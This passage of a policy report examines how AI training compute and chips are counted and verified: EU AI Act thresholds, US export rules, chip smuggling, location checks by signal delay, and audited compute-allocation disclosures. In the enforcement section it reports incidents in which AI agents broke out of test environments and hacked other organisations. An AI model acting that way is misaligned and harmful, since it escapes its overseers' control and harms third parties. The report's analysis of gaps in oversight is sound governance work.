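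Whether the smaller model escapes coverage may depend on who makes it. The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller versions of a covered model stay covered. That fits the Commission's broad idea of a model, which includes everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run. But the annex excludes the parent's training compute and makes no exception for a developer that distils its own model. A different company that does the distilling has a stronger case for leaving out the parent's compute.

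The guidelines also use "training compute" in two senses, so one model can have two correct totals. For the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a developer counts only the operations that contribute directly to adjusting the weights. For the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer also counts the operations used to generate synthetic data.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission asks developers for an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports R, the true total can be anywhere from 0.7R to 1.3R, so a report of 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with a true total of up to 1.235 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, report a figure below the threshold, and still meet the annex's standard of accuracy. The cluster of 16,000 H100s would take about four and a half days to perform the 0.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP that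 separate the reported 0.95 × 10²⁵ from the actual 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The margin is for honest uncertainty, so a developer whose logs showed 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would not be giving its best judgement if it reported 0.95 × 10²⁵. To prove this, the Commission would have to find out what the developer knew, for example that its engineers had measured utilisation at 40% while the developer used 32% in its estimate. The annex's request that developers document their assumptions helps a little.

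Because of the margin, a model estimated to be just below the threshold may actually have used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To find every model that might really be over the threshold, the Commission would have to check all estimates above about 0.77 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers have no duty to notify it of those below the threshold. The Act also waives the usual technical documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose a systemic risk. A developer whose estimate is just below the threshold may therefore avoid some of the documentation that would show whether the estimate was right. Requiring notice from 0.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP upwards would bring these cases to the Commission without adding to anyone's safety duties.

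### American thresholds

American lawmakers chose a threshold ten times higher than the EU's and said much less about how to count operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and also covered very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same threshold. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

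| Rule | Threshold | What the text says about the count |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data; the annex gives details |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Refers only to the computing power used to train the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Includes the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
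| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million | Also covers models distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million |

One model can have different lawful totals under these rules. Suppose a developer spends 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, 1.2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards good answers) and 2.0 × 10²⁵ on private synthetic data. The European total is 1.12 × 10²⁶. SB 53 lists the original run and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. If the developer leaves it out, the Californian total is 9.2 × 10²⁵, below the state's threshold. A court might decide that making the data was part of training, but until one does, the developer could defend either figure in California.

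The rules differ even more on distillation. The European annex leaves out the parent model's training compute, but New York's original text covered some distilled models because of their parent, whatever their own compute total. The American texts also count integer operations, while the European threshold mentions only floating-point ones. That makes little difference today, but it would if developers learned to train large models mainly with integer operations.

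Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, treats California's inclusion of retraining as a sign that regulators are moving from finished models towards the training process. It adds that the main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model. An international regime that added up the totals reported under national laws would be combining figures that cover different things. States would first have to agree on a list like the Commission's, then keep revising it as training methods changed.

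### Is training compute still worth counting?

Even with a perfect count, the rules could select the wrong models. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and reasoning models have weakened it further, as Erben and colleagues warned. The 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token of output, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much. The extra reasoning may let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, but it doesn't change the training total.

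Distillation also weakens the proxy, because a model with a low compute total can acquire abilities that took a lot of compute to develop in the model it was distilled from. Erben and colleagues also point to self-play, in which a model improves by practising against itself, and to frequent updates that make it hard to say when a model is new. The Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of that model, which deals with updates. It has no comparable answer for reasoning at run time, because the Act counts only computation done before deployment.

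Defenders of the threshold reply that it only has to work as a first filter. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, rather than as a measure of a particular level of ability. They argue that compute suits this purpose partly because outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets, and because high totals cost so much that small firms rarely reach them.

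A filter's mistakes are acceptable if someone corrects them later. When the European threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has the evidence and the motive to contest the classification. When it misses a dangerous one, the Commission has to discover this itself or hear of it from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and by then the model may already be on the market. Distillation and run-time reasoning mostly cause misses, so the prospect of later correction is least convincing as a reply to the strongest objection to the threshold. It still justifies keeping the threshold, because without it the Commission would have to look for every dangerous model with no filter at all. But a treaty that forbade training above a limit could not rely on the same reply, because the compute count alone would determine whether training was allowed.

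The threshold also covers more models than its defenders intended. Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above it in mid-2025. The Commission can raise the threshold, which would shorten the list, but then more models with strong abilities but low training compute would fall below it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

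The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Huxiu, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests on 29 August. In some of them, the office asked developers of leading models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Nothing in Mondaq's description suggests that the office asked for compute totals. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes that the office expects them to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

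The Commission then turned to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In October it asked both companies for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, although a spokesperson would confirm only the October requests. These cases concern how the companies assessed risk, so they may not test the rules for counting compute.

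The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, which leaves a gap in the compute count. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes questions about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. On a narrow reading, a developer could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, use it only for its own research and never report it. The guidelines limit this gap by treating a model as on the market if the developer's service to customers depends on it, but a model used only to help build its successor might still be excluded. If that model generated private training text for the successor, the developer would have to count the compute used to generate the text, but could argue that the annex excludes the compute used to train the model that generated it.

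The Commission has few ways to check the totals it does receive. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. The Commission can test a model's abilities, but Epoch AI found that estimates of training compute based on test scores are typically off by far more than 30%.

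Company records and employees are more promising sources. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office when enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and reserved the right to interview company staff. An engineer who had seen the logs could expose, perhaps years later, a false utilisation figure that no outsider could disprove. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would help in such a case, because each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

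Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large clusters to find undeclared training runs, but most of the chips are in the United States, beyond the reach of European inspectors.

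## Counting chips: United States export rules and location checks

American law applies much more widely than European law because it covers American-designed chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, decides who abroad may buy advanced AI chips. Since November 2026 it has also restricted who may rent them. BIS wants to keep these chips from China, not to measure the world's compute, but to enforce its rules it needed a unit of measurement, a threshold and regular reports from sellers. An international regime would need all three.

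### Total processing performance

BIS introduced its present unit, total processing performance (TPP), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, and the speed is the one without sparsity. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

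989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary, puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 TPP and its successor, the B300, at 54,000. The B300 scores higher because it is faster on 4-bit numbers. It is no faster on 8-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8-bit gains nothing from the extra 18,000 TPP.

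TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, which lets it run big models more quickly, but both chips score 15,832.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

A company that knows the threshold can design a chip to fall just below it, and Nvidia did so repeatedly for its Chinese customers. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure it later named TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and met both conditions. Nvidia slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes a second without changing its computing speed, and sold this version in China as the A800. It made a similar version of the H100, called the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

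A year later BIS dropped the condition about links and restricted every data-centre chip at or above 4,800 TPP, along with some slower ones. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) reports in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that BIS presented the changes as closing loopholes. One of the new lower thresholds was 2,400 TPP, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, and memory speed often determines how quickly a model can generate text. The chip was poor for training but good for inference, which reasoning models were making more important.

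BIS began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2026 it loosened its controls with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which lets it consider sales of the H200 to China case by case. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP and also limits their memory speed, a restriction the H20 had shown to be necessary.

Nvidia sold the A800, the H800 and the H20 legally by exploiting definitions in the rules, and BIS took about a year to respond each time. A regime that added up the TPP in a data centre would give designers less to gain than one that banned individual chips, since seven H20s would count for slightly more than one H100. But it would have to count every chip, whereas the American total covers only chips on BIS's control list and so omits those just below its thresholds.

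### The November 2026 rule

By 2025, a Chinese company could apparently rent the best American chips in Malaysia or Singapore, though it could not lawfully buy them. BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately, while the agency is still collecting comments.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review worked out how much hardware that is:

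| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The amount is small by the standards of AI training. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s deliver:

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

At that speed they would need about 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly 13 months, to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take them more than 50 years.

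The low threshold makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting an order. A Chinese company might still rent 750 H100s from each of ten data centres and, if it could combine them, reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days, so BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the only links are digital. Training one model across ten sites would probably link them, but a company could run a finished model, generate synthetic data or do small experiments across many sites without linking them, and stay below the threshold at each.

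The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because a chip installed there has never been exported.

Suppliers have to investigate their customers' customers. A company selling servers to a Malaysian data centre must obtain the centre's checks on who rents its machines and who owns those renters. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. A centre that later starts serving Chinese companies needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The law firm Katten says in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule also covers customers elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company.

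The presumption is useful in any reporting regime because it discourages withholding information. But the evidence still comes from the data centre's operator and passes through the chip seller. Both want the sale to go ahead, so neither is as independent as verification requires.

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. It may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent do not need the new licence if the supplier files monthly reports. These must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity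 and the date, according to another summary of the rule in the National Law Review (2026).

These reports could be the start of a chip register like those in several proposed treaties. But the list doesn't include serial numbers, so an inspector who found an H100 in Shenzhen couldn't use the reports to trace it to a particular sale. Each report also describes one transaction, and the supplier doesn't have to confirm a year later that the chips are still there.

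Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they may face future export restrictions. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Katten notes that this exemption contradicts the rule's preamble, under which existing operators of such systems also need a licence after 90 days.

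### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally ended a much broader system for counting chips, the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which President Biden's administration published five days before he left office. Under its tiers, eighteen close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced limits on chip imports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology*, most countries could buy up to 50,000 advanced GPUs, an approved company in one of them could buy up to 320,000 over two years, and orders of up to about 1,700 needed no licence. The limit for those small orders was 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, more than twice the trigger in the new rule.

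To apply the country limits, BIS would have had to keep a running total of chips for much of the world, which it never started doing. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month President Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS said the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and offended countries in the second tier. American chip companies had opposed it from the start. Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle said it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

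The United States, which wrote the Diffusion Rule, abandoned it after an election, before it had produced any data. The rule was easy to abandon because it was one agency's regulation, and other governments had made no commitments in return that they could withdraw in response.

The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime companies disagreed about which older controls still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the decision not to enforce the rule left an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China, and it was unclear how many chips were sold this way in the following year. BIS said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that such sales had needed a licence since 2023 and still did (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). Some of the chips may therefore have gone to Chinese companies because exporters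 misread the rules, and not through smuggling.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Estimates of smuggling differ by more than a factor of ten. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025.

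Analysts can add up the deals they know about. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This method gives a minimum, because smugglers conceal most deals. Analysts can also start from total sales and subtract the chips they can locate, but small errors in either number can greatly change the result. If Nvidia had sold 5 million chips and analysts could locate 95% of them, give or take three percentage points, between 100,000 and 400,000 would be missing. Some of those would be in warehouses or unidentified data centres.

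Prices provide a third clue. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s rose to $2.8 million. A high price suggests that controls have made chips scarce and that some still get through, but it is weak evidence of how many.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence but cover far fewer chips. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $34,000 each, $160 million would buy fewer than 5,000 chips, under 2% of Epoch AI's lowest figure. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up.

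The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says its business is lawful.

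The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's account of the case. The department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which had become criminal. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether companies sent servers on from Malaysia in breach of their declarations.

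In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and returned less than two weeks later. On the day of his return, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence for American goods and will probably not get one. Commerce's stated ground for the listing was a "significant risk" of diversion, and it does not claim that any diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that Alibaba called the decision an error and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips.

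Even if Megaspeed is innocent, the case shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion under a tracking system. About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the listing. Part of the delay may have been political, and better tracking would not shorten that part. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had held back to protect relations with China.

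### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

An inspector can confirm a chip's location by visiting, but visits are slow and someone can move the chip the next day. The Tech Portal mentions reports that American authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments. A cheaper method would let the chip prove its location over the internet.

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would allow for a radio link, which can carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres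 a second, and conclude only that the chip is within 600 kilometres.

Suppose the server and the chip are both meant to be in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 by radio. A 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hong Kong. The owner can't defeat this check by moving the chip to Hong Kong and leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it, since only the chip can sign the number.

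A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong, or it could be in Singapore behind a congested network. Because the owner can add delay but can't remove it, the test can confirm that a chip is near a server but can't prove that it has moved away. The test also can't tell apart nearby places on opposite sides of a border. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is so close to Singapore that the delays would differ by a fraction of a millisecond.

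If someone extracts the key from a chip, a computer in Singapore can answer the location check while the chip works elsewhere. Chips that are broken, in storage or deliberately disconnected don't answer, so a verifier would still have to visit some sites to find out why. The check also doesn't identify who is using a chip. A Malaysian data centre that rented every machine to a Chinese company would pass, which is why the November rule relies on customer records.

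Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that can estimate a chip's location in this way. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips and require companies to report suspected diversion. Global News still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate in mid-November 2026. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

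### Malaysia and the San Francisco Declaration

Countries that host data centres can collect evidence that American agencies cannot easily get. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures can be checked against each other. An H100 in use draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. If a centre imported that many and its meter showed 3 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else. The check depends on Malaysia reading the meter itself or getting the figure from the electricity company.

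The United States is also building a coalition, Pax Silica, to protect the AI supply chain. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules on sensitive technology. The signatories plan five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security hubs. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how the participants will pay for and monitor them.

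So far this is a statement of intent, and its success depends on whether access to chips, minerals and energy changes, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, did not sign. Neither did Malaysia or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Singapore signed, and the next day BIS named it one of the five countries with a higher risk of diversion.

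### Objections from industry and China

Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. It said that Chinese companies that can't rent American chips have more reason to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei more money to invest in catching up. The counterargument is that Huawei can't yet supply enough chips. It makes only a small share of the world's AI chips, and Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity before the rule arrived, which suggests that they had no equivalent at home. Both claims can be right if the controls restrict Chinese companies now but become less effective as Huawei expands.

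Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to regulate rentals. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, cites earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. BIS can answer that it licenses the chips, which the law clearly covers, and only attaches conditions to their use. That argument is less convincing for a data centre that has owned its chips for years. BIS also claims that a 2023 control already covered centres where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, and it has invited companies to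 report their own past violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

Nvidia has argued that compulsory tracking or shutdown features would give hackers a way into its chips. A location check that only signs a number and measures a delay does not need to be able to shut a chip down or read its data, so the objection is stronger against remote shutdown. Buyers may not trust this distinction, though. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and cited American calls for tracking.

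China objects to the whole approach. Its foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of American law in other countries, and said it broke an understanding between the two governments. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) accused the signatories of building an exclusive circle and politicising the supply chain. American officials reply that they are entitled to set conditions on their own technology and that Chinese companies were using rentals to get round an existing ban. That is a reasonable defence of export controls, but China gets nothing in return for cooperating with them, so Chinese buyers have a strong incentive to hide their American chips.

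## Counting chip time by use: audited disclosures from AI companies

Sales records can show that a data centre received 10,000 chips, but not whether its owner uses them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between kinds of work, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, sets out a method for doing this.

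The aim is "pacing", or delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of AI capability. Lifland argues that holding back large training runs is not enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods while those runs were on hold, and the next approved run could produce a sudden jump in capability. A government could slow the research itself by capping the share of compute a company uses for it, for example at 10%. He thinks rules about safeguards need the same figures, because a company could switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody monitors. He has "medium" confidence in these arguments.

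### From job logs to a published share

Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, the chip type, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also list the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that it started. For customer use, it would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later trains on the material. It would also include the text, unless the company has agreed by contract not to keep a copy, in which case an auditor would have to judge the job without reading the text.

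The company then converts its different chips to one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The conversion can change the result a great deal. Suppose a company serves customers with 40,000 H100s and does research on 20,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, all of them running full time:

| How the company counts one B300 | Research share |
|---|---|
| As one chip | 33% |
| As 2.27 H100s, by speed on 8-bit numbers | 53% |
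| As 3.41 H100s, by total processing performance | 63% |

A company under a cap would want to use the ratio that made its research look smallest. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which would let outsiders redo the calculation. A regulator could go further and set the same ratios for everyone in advance. But no single ratio suits every job, because chips also differ in memory.

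Next, people and AI classifiers sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experiments to improve algorithms, preparing data, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development (R&D) | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the material feeds back into training | 2% |
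| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 64% and the 2% that feeds back into training add up to 66%, the share they assign to a company that is not pacing. In their matching example of a company that is pacing, capabilities work takes 20% and customers get 51%.

These shares depend on how the company classifies chip time. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities R&D if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Suppose a quarter of the 64% went on work with both effects, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably. If the rule classified work by its main purpose and the company declared that purpose to be safety, its headline share would fall from 66% to 50%, even though every chip did the same work. Leaving idle chips out of the total would instead raise the 66% to 71%.

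Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to write, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains through permitted work. That condition is hard to meet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 forerunner of these proposals, predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that companies will know far more about the mixture than any regulator.

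The August proposal addresses this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. Each company would spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research. A company could still do capabilities work under the safety label, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies would keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

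Disclosures also need to estimate idle chips, which include spares for failed machines, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. If 7% of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents were idle, that would be about 122,000, more than enough to hide a large project. Electricity records would help an auditor here, as they could in Malaysia's data centres.

The company would publish its shares about every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of that compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they used a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%. A mislabelled project could still go undetected after being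 sampled, since the company writes the description, so the auditor would need to draw the sample and read the code.

### How much could a company hide?

Lifland wants the auditor to confirm the reported shares and rule out undeclared compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors could verify both the amount of compute and its allocation now or soon, but Dean and Larsen judge their own basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to "~6%" even under that pressure.

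In their summary of the claim, the 6% has no stated base. It could mean percentage points of the company's total compute, or 6% of the reported capabilities share. The difference is large:

| Reported capabilities share | True share if the error is 6 points of total compute | True share if the error is 6% of the reported share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 21.2% |
| 10% | 16% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 11% | 5.3% |

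It is safer to plan for the reading in points of total compute, because a hidden project takes chips from the whole stock. For a company that has come down from 66% to a reported 20%, a true figure of 26% would still be a big reduction. Under Lifland's 10% cap, the same six-point gap would let a company do 60% more capabilities work than the rule allowed, and under the August proposal's 5% allowance, more than twice as much. Six points of OpenAI's compute would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that much compute could match the largest known training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 140 days.

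The 6% is also a forecast about a kind of auditing that has only been proposed, so there is no record of caught and missed cheating to test it against. A regulator could estimate what share of cheating auditors catch by having a separate team plant mislabelled jobs in a company's logs and counting how many the auditor found. Until someone does that, a cap would need a margin well above 6 points.

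### Liability and auditors' pay

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures in documents where false statements are punishable. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move the figures into financial disclosures or bring them under a regulation with serious penalties. They also expect that a chief executive and board who might be liable for a false figure would want their own staff to check it first.

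Dean and Larsen also describe problems that liability would not solve. Executives may lie anyway, and employees may conspire without the executives' knowledge. A company may also follow the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose, for example by getting outside firms to do the work on their own chips. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is not doing this. A company that did it anyway would be lying outright, which is easier to prosecute than a dubious reading of the rules.

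An auditor is only useful if it is willing to contradict the company. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, which can discourage auditors from doing so. Enron, an American energy company, hid large debts before it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting as for the audit, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen both incomes. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Companies still paid for their audits, but the act barred auditors from selling them most consulting services, gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

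So an audit can still be sound when the audited company pays for it, if someone else chooses the auditor and inspects its work. Compute auditors would need at least those protections. They would also have less guidance than accountants, who apply detailed standards developed over decades, because nobody has written equivalent standards for classifying AI research. The few organisations with the right skills also depend on AI companies for access. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited METR to do this, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and a company can choose not to invite a reviewer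 back.

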